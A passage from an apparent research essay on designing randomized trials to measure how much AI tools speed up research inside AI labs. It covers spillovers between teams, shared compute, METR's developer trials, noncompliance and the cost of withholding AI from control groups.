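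The trial therefore has to measure what each group's changes contribute before the lab merges them. One way is to save a copy of the recipe on the first day and test every proposed change against that copy. In the example, the lab would then find a saving of 20% from the treatment group and 10% from the control group.

This works less well when the groups are working on the same ideas. Suppose the treatment group finds an improvement in week 3 that the control group would have found in week 6. Once the improvement is in the recipe, the control group drops its project and gets no credit. The trial attributes the whole improvement to AI, though AI only brought it forward by three weeks. If teams registered their projects and dated each result, the records would show how often this happens, but not when the abandoned projects would have succeeded.

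Separate scoring also doesn't remove spillovers in how the teams work. A control team's idea may depend on a tool that a treated team built last month, and testing the idea against an old recipe doesn't undo that help.

### Keeping the groups apart

Researchers who worry about spillovers usually randomize clusters, meaning whole groups of people who work together. An AI lab could use its records of code reviews, joint projects and messages to sort its teams into clusters that rarely interact with each other. Everything that happens inside a cluster then counts toward that cluster's result, as it does for a team when whole teams are randomized.

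The drawback is that a lab has few such sets. If the hypothetical lab's 30 teams fall into six clusters of five, there are only 20 ways to choose three clusters for AI. Even the most lopsided result, in which all three clusters in one group outperform all three in the other, would happen by chance one time in ten. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) gives eight clusters as the bare minimum for statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and recommends randomizing the smallest units that contamination allows. The clusters of an AI lab also do different work. If the lottery gives AI to the pretraining teams and withholds it from the teams that build evaluations, the trial's result will reflect differences between the two kinds of research as well as the effect of AI.

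Medical statisticians disagree about whether contamination alone justifies randomizing by cluster. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, argues that it is often better to randomize individuals, accept some contamination and recruit more people. In his example, a trial that needs 116 participants without contamination needs 236 if 30% of the control group gets the treatment. Clustering can easily increase the required sample by as much. The sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. For teams of eight, it doubles when ρ is about 0.14, which is not implausible for people who share a project.

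But Torgerson's remedy only helps a trial detect an effect. A lab wants to know how large the effect is, and in the earlier example a bigger sample would just give a more precise estimate of 1.54. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* also objects that recruiting more people cannot by itself solve the problem. Clustering doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In the simulations in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, cluster trials were sometimes at least as biased as individually randomized ones. For a lab, spillover is a better reason than contamination to randomize teams, because the lab can't prevent teammates from reading one another's code.

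Researchers must also stay on their teams, because the groups stop being comparable if people who want the new model transfer to teams that have it. The lab should fix the list of team members before randomly assigning teams to groups, and keep counting each person in their original group even if that person later moves.

Buffer groups are an easier way to reduce contact between the treatment and control groups. The lab leaves out of the comparison the teams that work closely with both, such as those that maintain shared infrastructure. With ten teams in treatment, ten in control and ten as a buffer, it loses a third of its data, and the result no longer covers the teams whose work affects the most people. The lab could also separate only the reviews, by having treated teams review one another's code. Any extra reviewing caused by the AI tools would then slow down the treatment group instead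 of the control group, so the comparison would count it against the tools. This doesn't work when the only person who understands a system is in the control group.

### Recording who was exposed

The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested monitoring the control group for AI use, blocking AI on their network or giving them restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to breaking the rules. AI developers already do much of this monitoring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI has reported figures on coding agent use, broken down by researcher and by research task.

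Removing rule breakers from the data, as some of the experts would do, is risky because they may be the people with the hardest problems or the most to gain from AI, and removing them changes who is in the control group. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier effect as a secondary check. Usage logs miss personal accounts, and they record who called a model but not who benefited from the answer.

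To study spillovers, the lab can record each team's exposure, for example the share of the code it relies on that comes from treated teams. Suppose the lab sorts teams by whether most of their collaborators have AI, and measures the average number of experiments a team completes per month.

| | Most collaborators without AI | Most collaborators with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control teams | 10 | 12 |
| Treated teams | 18 | 20 |

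Having the tool adds 8 experiments, having collaborators with the tool adds 2, and having both adds 10. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls these the direct, indirect and total effects. Vaccine researchers also have to separate them, because a vaccinated person also protects the neighbors.

Randomly choosing which teams get AI doesn't make all teams equally likely to be exposed to it through collaborators. A team that works with ten others will almost always have a collaborator with AI, while a team that works with only one often won't. Well-connected teams may also be better, which would bias a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed teams. The lab knows which teams work together and how the draw was run, so it can calculate each team's chance of a given level of exposure and adjust for it.

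A two-stage lottery gives more control over exposure. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, first randomized how many households in each village would get the program, and then which ones. Comparing untreated households in treated villages with households in untreated villages measured the spillover. The method assumes that people affect others in their own village but not in neighboring villages. If all of a lab's teams build on one recipe, the whole lab is like a single village, so it has no separate untreated group for this comparison.

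*Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* also points out that two-stage designs may be infeasible when people's sets of neighbors overlap, as they can inside a lab. If all 29 other teams depend on one infrastructure team, they are all exposed when that team gets AI and none are exposed when it doesn't, so the lab can't compare exposed teams with unexposed ones in either case.

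### Delaying merges

The lab can create that missing comparison by keeping two copies of the codebase and recipe for a while and merging each group's work only into its own copy. This blocks the most important spillovers and lets both groups finish projects they would otherwise abandon. The lab can also train a small model from each copy at the end, so that each group has its own model.

Delaying the sharing of results between groups would slow a company that is racing its competitors. Suppose the lab's algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, or about 20% more efficient in two months, and each group makes half of that progress. After two months without sharing, each group would need almost 10% more compute to get the same result than if they had shared everything. The lab would also have to merge two diverged codebases, which gets harder as AI writes more code. A delay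 of a few weeks, limited to changes in the training recipe, seems more realistic than a complete split.

The two small models would give only one result per group, as the two teams in Project Fetch did. The lab would therefore have to repeat the exercise several times, with a new draw each time, before it could attribute the difference to AI.

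## Shared compute and the gap between partial and lab-wide effects

Even if a lab kept two copies of its codebase, the treatment and control groups would run their experiments on the same machines. A team sped up by AI has more ideas to test, and if it gets more compute to test them, some of that compute comes from teams without AI. The partial rollout effect, which is the gap between the groups while only some teams have the tool, can then be much larger than the lab's gain from giving the tool to everyone.

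### How labor and compute combine

To estimate the difference, a lab needs a formula for how much research a team produces from its labor and its compute. Redwood Research based its conversion from faster staff to faster research on this one:

research = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes a team's staff four times as fast at everything they do, the team's labor rises from 1 to 4. The formula is another Cobb-Douglas production function, so adding 1% to labor adds about 0.55% to research. Doubling labor alone raises research by 46%, and doubling compute alone raises it by 37%. Doubling both doubles research, because the exponents add up to 1.

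Redwood is unsure of the exponents and thinks 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, are also somewhat plausible. The choice makes a big difference to the results, which are based on the assumption that larger training runs supply a third of overall AI progress.

| Exponent on labor | Research from fourfold labor | Overall AI progress from fourfold labor | Labor needed to double overall progress |
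|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 times | 1.34 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 2.14 times | 1.76 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.64 times | 2.09 times | 3.7 times |

A lab could compare the exponents with its own budget. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the standard result that when a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That looks closer to 0.3 than to 0.55, but that cost also includes the final training runs, so salaries must be a larger share of research spending alone.

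In Redwood's formula, enough labor can get any amount of research out of a fixed amount of compute. The rival view is that labor and compute substitute poorly for each other. Somebody has to test each idea, and past a certain point, more or better researchers can't make up for a shortage of machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a nonprofit research group, expresses this view with a formula in which both inputs have equal weight:

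research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, labor^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so with compute fixed at 1, research can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). A ρ of −0.4, which corresponds to an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing, puts the ceiling at about 6 times the current pace.

| Labor, with compute fixed | Redwood's formula | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
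| 4 times | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

For a fourfold increase in labor, the two formulas give similar answers, and the uncertainty about Redwood's exponents matters more than the choice of formula. The dispute about substitution becomes important when someone uses a trial of today's tools to predict the effect of much stronger ones. Redwood trusts its formula only for increases of less than about 30 times.

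### A trial on half the teams

Suppose each of the hypothetical lab's 30 teams starts with one unit of labor and one unit of compute, and produces one unit of research. The lab gives 15 of the teams AI, which makes their labor four times as effective.

If every team has a fixed compute quota, each treated team produces 4^0.55 = 2.14 units and each control team still produces 1. Giving AI to all 30 teams would also raise each team's output to 2.14, so the trial's estimate of the lab-wide effect is correct.

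Now suppose the lab sends compute wherever it adds the most research. An extra unit adds more research on a treated team, so the lab moves compute from control teams until moving more would gain nothing. Under Redwood's formula, that happens when each team's compute is proportional to its effective labor. The treated teams have four times as much effective labor, so they end up with 1.6 units of compute each and the control teams with 0.4.

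| | Team with AI | Team without AI | Ratio | Average per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team has AI | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Half have AI, fixed quotas | 2.14 | 1 | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| Half have AI, compute moves | 2.65 | 0.66 | 4.0 | 1.66 |
| All have AI | 2.14 | – | – | 2.14 |

The measured ratio is 4.0, almost twice the lab-wide gain. Moving compute from control teams to treated teams raises the treated teams' output and lowers the control teams' output, and both effects widen the gap. At full rollout every team has AI, so there are no control teams to take compute from.

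The 4.0 is still informative. When every team has the same compute per unit of labor, each team's output is proportional to its labor, so the ratio equals the serial labor acceleration. This holds for any exponents and also under the formula with poor substitution. But the lab would be wrong to treat 4.0 as its research acceleration.

Real labs probably fall between the two cases, because managers hand out compute partly by habit and seniority. If treated teams got 1.2 units of compute and control teams got 0.8, the ratio would be 2.57. If the lab instead gave control teams the larger share to make up for their lack of AI, the ratio would be 1.79.

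Dividing each team's output by the compute it used, to correct for differences in compute, can erase the effect entirely. When compute moves freely, treated teams produce 2.65 / 1.6 = 1.66 units of research per unit of compute, and control teams produce 0.66 / 0.4, which is the same. A proper correction requires the exponent on compute, which the lab doesn't know.

Fixed quotas avoid this problem, and in the example they reduce the lab's research output during the trial by only about 5% compared with letting compute move between teams. The loss would be larger for teams that occasionally need a large part of the pool for one experiment. Quotas could also hide a real benefit of full rollout. If AI helps some teams more than others, the lab can gain a little more by moving compute toward the teams AI helps most, even when every team has it.

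### The compute that agents use

So far, the example has ignored the compute that agents need to run, which the lab may have to take from the pool it uses for experiments. Suppose the agents use 20% of that pool at full rollout. Each team then has 0.8 units left for experiments, and the lab-wide gain falls from 2.14 to 1.94. If the agents used half the pool, the gain would be 1.57. They would have to use about 82% of the pool to cancel the gain.

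Whether a trial detects this loss depends on whose compute the agents use. If each treated team runs its agents on its own quota, the treated teams produce 1.94 units of output and the control teams 1, which is the correct ratio. If the lab instead sets aside compute for agents first and divides the rest equally, then with half the teams treated, the agents use 10% of the pool and every team has 0.9 units of compute left. Both groups lose the same percentage of their output, so the ratio stays at 2.14 and the trial does not detect the loss. A lab could also borrow machines that normally serve customers, which might be easy for 15 teams and too expensive for 30.

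Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of labs' research budgets goes to running agents. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be almost anything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and Chan and colleagues consider this one of the more straightforward things for a company to track. A lab running a trial would need the same records for each team, with agents and experiments listed separately.

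### From research to overall progress

Redwood guesses that better algorithms supply about two thirds of AI progress. If so, fourfold labor would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3). If the lab mistook the ratio of 4.0 for its research acceleration, it would calculate that progress was 3 times as fast (2/3 × 4 + 1/3). The same tools would seem to fall short of Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress or to pass it easily, depending on how the lab divided compute during the trial.

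Cotra does the calculation in reverse. She starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, and asks how much faster the staff must be if AI is the cause. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Redwood's weighting gives the lower figure, and the higher one would follow if algorithms supplied only half of the progress. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. She then gives labor and compute exponents of 0.5 each, so labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

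Up to this point, Cotra and Redwood nearly agree. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to increase by a factor of 6.25 with Cotra's exponents and 5.3 with Redwood's. Cotra's final figure of about 10 also allows for easy discoveries running out sooner, whereas Redwood's formula describes research effort at a single moment. Comparing groups in a trial wouldn't detect this faster depletion, since both groups are searching for the same remaining discoveries.

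Both calculations leave out the extra compute that Tadepalli argues a lab has reason to buy when its researchers get faster. By Redwood's formula, if a lab doubled its experiment compute on top of its usual growth, its staff would need to be only 3 times as fast, instead of 5.3 times, to double overall progress. To work out AI's share of progress from a trial, outsiders would therefore also need to know how much the lab's experiment compute had grown.

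### How much compute limits research

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much labor. Experiment compute would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra compute. The researchers estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

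Redwood's formula would give a multiplier of about 28 for overall progress, although 900 is far outside the range in which Redwood trusts it. With Redwood's two-thirds weighting, the researchers' answers correspond to an exponent on labor of between 0.13 and 0.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Redwood's figures are for speed, and 30 copies working side by side are worth less than one person working 30 times as fast. The answers still suggest that, when labor is very abundant, compute limits research at least as much as Redwood assumes.

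The interviews also suggest that what limits progress differs between kinds of research. Small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Large experiments are limited by compute, and small ones can't always replace them because some techniques work only in large models. A lab's trial might therefore find a large effect in teams that fine-tune existing models and a small one in teams that work on pretraining. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks and spoke to them in March 2024, before anyone had used capable coding agents, so the interviews are weak evidence about a lab in 2026.

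In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate from company data how easily labor and compute replace each other. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, labs should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu compared these prices and quantities at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 data points, each covering one company in one year.

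They estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. But as models grow, a realistic experiment also needs more compute. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could support, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

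The data can't show which estimate is better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a lab could run, so the second estimate reflects only how headcount changed with prices after accounting for training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

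Forethought argues against applying estimates from manufacturing to AI research. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about 2, and they describe hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same machines. A skeptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency doesn't increase their number. Forethought answers that over the past ten years training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. It concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

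The argument about the past ten years is the strongest of these, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into developing 36 improvements to pretraining, and found that the compute used for the more demanding ones doubled every year. Labs may have needed that much or may have used it because it was available.

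Anthropic's recent experience doesn't settle the question either. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck there that would prevent further acceleration, but compute was growing quickly at the time. Kwa (2026) calculates that tripling compute every year would by itself multiply a lab's effective research input by about 1.6 annually. A lab that keeps adding compute at that rate may never find out how much progress its researchers would make if its compute stopped growing.

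### Varying the share of teams with AI

Economists have the same problem when they study programs that help people find work. Suppose a city has 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies. Half of the job seekers get help, and 25 of them find jobs, compared with 15 of the others. The program seems to raise the chance of finding a job from 30% to 50%, but 40 people would have found jobs without it. The vacancies correspond to the lab's compute.

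Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, looked for this effect in France with a two-stage lottery like the one in the Honduras health trial. In each of 235 local labor markets, they randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who would get help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), a presentation of the experiment, says the participants were unemployed people under 30 with at least two years of college, and the help was a caseworker with 30 clients instead of 120.

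After eight months, those who got help were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who didn't. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible people who didn't get help, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the program had very little net benefit. An experiment that compared people only within each market would have made the program look much better.

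The same design would show the effect of shared compute if there were many labs to randomize. The table gives the results of Redwood's formula for labs where compute moves freely and AI makes labor four times as effective.

| Share of teams with AI | Team with AI | Team without AI | Lab average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 3.11 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 2.65 | 0.66 | 1.66 |
| 75% | 2.35 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
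| All | 2.14 | – | 2.14 |

In every lab with both kinds of team, teams with AI produce four times as much as teams without it. That figure overstates the lab-wide gain because, across labs, teams without AI produce less as more of their colleagues get it. The lab-wide gain is 2.14, found by comparing the last row with the first.

A single lab with one pool of compute can be in only one row at a time. It could move through the rows by changing the share of teams with AI every few months, but its compute would also be growing. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, by You's estimate. If a lab's experiment compute grew that fast while it went from no teams with AI to all of them over a year, its research output would rise about fourfold, by a factor of 2.14 from AI and 1.87 from the added compute. Changing the share in random order would help separate the two effects, but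 many projects take longer than a few months, so work done at one share would produce results after the lab had switched to the next. The lab could also freeze its experiment compute during the study, but few developers would accept that.

Alternatively, the lab could divide its 30 teams into ten separate compute pools of three teams, each with a tenth of the machines, and give AI to every team in five randomly chosen pools. Compute could still move within a pool, but not between pools with AI and pools without it, so the comparison would give the lab-wide gain of 2.14. Adding a few pools in which only some teams have AI would show how much compute those teams take from the others. Giving each team a fixed quota is the extreme version of this design, with 30 pools of one team each. Larger pools allow larger experiments but leave fewer pools to randomize, and even with ten pools, no team could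 run an experiment that needs more than a tenth of the lab's machines.

A lab could also randomize compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute to measure how well one replaces the other. They warn that this would be expensive, and propose AI labor as a cheaper substitute for human labor. A trial that already assigns AI by lot would only need a second lottery to decide which teams get double the usual compute quota. Under Redwood's formula, doubling the quota raises a team's output by 37% with or without AI, and measuring the actual increase would give the lab its own exponent on compute. If ρ were −0.4, AI would multiply output by 1.82 on a normal quota and by 2.0 on a double one, but 30 teams would probably be too few to detect that difference.

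The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues mention is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both doubled. A manager who agreed with Redwood's formula would answer 46%, 37% and 100%.

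## Refusal, noncompliance and the cost of withholding AI

Whatever a lab randomizes, some of its researchers have to work without the tool for a while, and the more useful the tool is, the less willing they will be to do so. METR had this problem when it repeated its early-2025 trial with newer tools.

### METR's second trial

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 open-source developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR again decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

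Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported separate results for the returning and the new developers.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI made the returning developers about 1.22 times as fast and the new ones 1.04 times as fast, but neither result is statistically significant. METR (2026) thinks both figures are probably too low, mainly because developers avoided working without AI.

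Some developers declined to take part, and more than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them for tasks they chose themselves. Developers who expect the most from AI have the most reason to refuse. If they are right about their own gains, those who remain are the ones AI helps least. METR had also cut its pay, which probably led to more refusals, though METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

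Others joined but kept certain tasks out of the randomization. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If a developer has ten tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, the average saving is 30%. If she holds back three of the four tasks where AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is 17%.

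Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the draw had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This can do more damage than withholding tasks before the draw, which still leaves a fair comparison for the tasks that remain. If developers abandon tasks because of the draw, the two groups of finished tasks are no longer alike.

Suppose each group has four tasks that would take 1, 1, 2 and 8 hours by hand, and AI halves the time each task takes. The average time per task should be 3 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it. If developers without AI give up on the 8-hour task, their average for completed tasks falls to 1.33 hours, and AI appears to slow people down by about 13%. METR's analysis adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, which would correct some of this error, but not if they gave up on tasks that turned out harder than expected. METR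 judged unfinished tasks to be a less severe problem than refusals and held-back tasks.

METR describes its estimate as a likely lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. That description seems right for their speed but is less certain for the value of their work, because some developers said they had started choosing tasks that suit AI agents.

### How much the missing work could matter

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's public data and estimated that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

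TFD then makes a rough allowance for selection. It assumes that half the tasks are missing and that AI would have saved 7 percentage points more on those (the difference between 12% and 5%). It also assumes that half the developers are missing and that they gain as much as the developer with the largest gain. Under these assumptions, the saving rises to about 20%.

TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor a high figure and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. But those assumptions still treat the missing work as similar to the work in the data. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, AI saves 90% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that developers held back 30% of their tasks, and that AI makes those ten times as fast and saves 6% on the others. The geometric average saving would be about 52%, which makes the work about twice as fast. The trial can't distinguish this case from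 one where the missing tasks are like the rest. The tenfold gain is only a developer's forecast, though, and the forecasts in METR's first trial were badly wrong.

METR has considered randomizing developers instead of tasks. Each participant would use AI for all of their work or none of it, so nobody could keep particular tasks out of the randomization. But METR expects that more developers would refuse to take part, since they might lose AI for all of their work, and effects would also be harder to detect. A lab has an advantage because it can draw tasks from its own project records and include all its staff by default. Its researchers could still quit or complain, but they couldn't quietly leave out the tasks where AI helps them most.

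### When people ignore the assignment

Researchers could, however, ignore their assignment. Suppose the lab randomly assigns researchers to have AI or not, and finds afterward that 90% of the treatment group and 15% of the control group used it. The natural logarithm of output is on average 0.45 higher in the treatment group, so that group produced e^0.45, or about 1.57, times as much as the control group.

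This figure is the intention-to-treat effect, since it counts everyone in the group the lab assigned them to. It understates what AI does for the people who use it, because assignment changed the behavior of only some of the staff. Suppose nobody does the reverse of what the lab assigns. The researchers then fall into these groups:

| | Share of researchers | Use AI if assigned to it | Use AI if assigned to work without it |
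|---|---|---|---|
| Always use AI | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Comply with the assignment | 75% | Yes | No |
| Never use AI | 10% | No | No |

People who always or never use AI work the same way whichever group they are in, so they contribute nothing to the gap. The whole gap of 0.45 must come from the 75% who comply:

complier effect = 0.45 / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.60

Since e^0.60 is 1.82, AI makes the compliers 1.82 times as productive.

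Besides a random draw, this calculation requires that the assignment affect output only by changing whether people use AI. If losing the draw also demoralized the control group and lowered its output by about 5%, then 0.05 of the gap would not come from AI use. The complier effect would be 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53, which corresponds to 1.70 times the output. The calculation also assumes that one person's AI use doesn't affect another's output, which is often false in a lab.

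The estimate also depends on who counts as a user. Suppose counting anyone who opened the tool even once raises the control group's measured usage from 15% to 50%. The denominator falls to 0.40 and the estimated effect rises to 3.08 times, although nobody's work has changed. A lab should therefore decide before the trial how much use counts, and report how the result changes under other definitions.

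Even a correct complier effect leaves out a quarter of the researchers, the 15% who use AI against the rules and the 10% who never use it. The first group probably has the most to gain from AI. If AI makes them 4.5 times as productive and would do nothing for the second group, the average effect across the lab is about 1.96 times, compared with 1.82 for compliers. The trial can't measure either group's gains, because the first group never works without AI and the second never works with it.

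A lab can't calculate either effect properly if people who give up disappear from the data, as they did in METR's trial. It can avoid this by counting what each researcher has delivered by a fixed date, so that someone who abandons a project stays in the comparison and is recorded as having delivered less.

### What a control group costs

Suppose the hypothetical lab takes AI away from 24 of its 240 researchers. If AI multiplies each person's output by m, the lab loses this share of its total output:

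loss = 0.10 × (1 − 1/m)

| AI multiplies output by | Output lost | Loss over a 60-day trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 2 days of output |
| 2 | 5% | 3 days |
| 2.5 | 6% | 3.6 days |
| 10 | 9% | 5.4 days |

The third row uses Kwa's central estimate for researchers at Anthropic. The loss can't exceed 10%, however powerful the tool is, because that is the most these 24 people could have contributed. Research may slow by less than the table indicates, since it also depends on experiment compute. With fixed compute quotas, Redwood's formula implies that research falls by 3.2% if AI doubles the staff's productivity and by 7.2% if AI increases their productivity tenfold.

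As AI makes people more productive, the working time lost to a trial grows much faster if everyone must finish the same tasks. A task that takes an hour with AI takes two hours without it if AI doubles productivity, and ten hours if AI multiplies it by ten. METR (2026) warns that randomized trials may become increasingly expensive for this reason. A lab can limit the lost time by fixing how long people go without AI and measuring how much they get done.

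Withholding AI from a small control group loses the lab little output but gives a less precise estimate. If results vary equally in both groups, comparing 24 people with 216 is about as informative as comparing 43 with 43. Splitting all 240 researchers evenly would reduce the margin of error by 40%, but the lab would lose 25% of its output if AI doubled productivity and 45% if AI multiplied it by ten. Few developers would accept losses that large for two months.

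Three days is a short delay, but developers are wary of giving competitors any advantage. When METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company this protective of its lead will probably also hesitate to slow itself down. If one of the 24 is the only person who can fix a failing training run, slowing her down could also set the lab back far more than her share of the staff would suggest. The lab could exempt such people before the draw, but it would then learn nothing about them.

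Damage to staff morale could reduce a lab's output more than working without AI does. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A researcher who feels that way, and whose colleagues still have AI, might take a job elsewhere. If two average researchers resigned and the lab couldn't replace them for a year, it would lose another three days of output, as much as it loses from the whole trial when AI doubles productivity.

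Paying researchers to give up AI tools might help. In METR's survey about giving up these tools, the median answer was 29% of salary. If the lab paid its 24 researchers that much extra for two months, the total would be about 14 months of one researcher's salary, which a large developer could easily afford. But half the respondents wanted more, and some named sums above their entire estimated pay. The 29% figure is also rough, because METR used a model's guesses about respondents' salaries.

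The developer has to weigh these drawbacks against the value of the answer. A two-month trial that lowers output by 5% loses about 0.8% of a year's work. If the result helped the developer divide its compute better between agents and experiments, and so raised output by 1% over the following year, the gain would exceed the loss. The answer could be worth much more to outsiders who want to know whether AI caused a doubling in the pace of progress, but the developer loses the output. A developer may even prefer not to know the answer if the trial could show that it has crossed a safety threshold.

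### Cheaper contrasts

A lab can further reduce the losses from withholding AI by doing so for shorter periods or by varying something other than whether people have AI, though each option measures a different effect.

| Contrast | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A short paid period without AI | How much do people lose if AI disappears now? |
| The newest model against the previous one | How much does the upgrade add? |
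| A larger usage budget for some people | Would using more AI than today raise output? |
| Encouragement for some people | How much do those who need a push gain from AI? |
| An outage | How much work is lost when AI fails without warning? |

METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people comply. The hypothetical lab could take AI away from 24 researchers for one working week. If AI makes them 2.5 times as productive, the lab would lose about a third of one day's output. Researchers should agree to take part before they learn which group they are in. Otherwise, those who would lose the most without AI will drop out of the control group but not the other group. The lab could also randomly vary the bonus it offers. If the measured effect of AI is larger in the group offered a higher bonus, where more people joined, the people who refused the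 lower bonus probably had more to lose from going without AI.

A week without AI may exaggerate AI's contribution, since people are out of practice at working without it and have planned their projects around having it. The week can also hide some of the loss, because a researcher might spend it reading and catching up on meetings, then do her coding when she gets AI back. The lab should therefore count output over the following weeks as well.

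Comparing two models avoids most refusals, because every participant has AI. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The task is close to the work of an AI lab, but it is only one task, and it has a clear score.

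The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends repeating such comparisons with every new model. It estimates that testing a model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in AI research. It also warns of a bias toward large effects, because developers train their models on tasks that are easy to grade, and a new model may improve more on those tasks than on the rest of people's work.

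Comparing each model only with the one before also makes the total change easy to miss. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point keeps moving and a large change looks like a series of small ones. A lab could guard against this by keeping one old model as a fixed comparison, at least until staff become as unwilling to use it as they are to work without AI.

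Randomly assigned usage budgets are useful if researchers already run into limits on their AI use. The lab could double the limit for a random half of them and see whether they get more done. Nobody loses any access, but the experiment measures only the value of additional use, which is probably much lower than the average value of use. A researcher's first $1,000 of AI use a month might raise her output by 60% and the next $1,000 by only 5%. Someone who took the 5% as typical would greatly underestimate what AI contributes. The result would still help the lab decide how much to spend.

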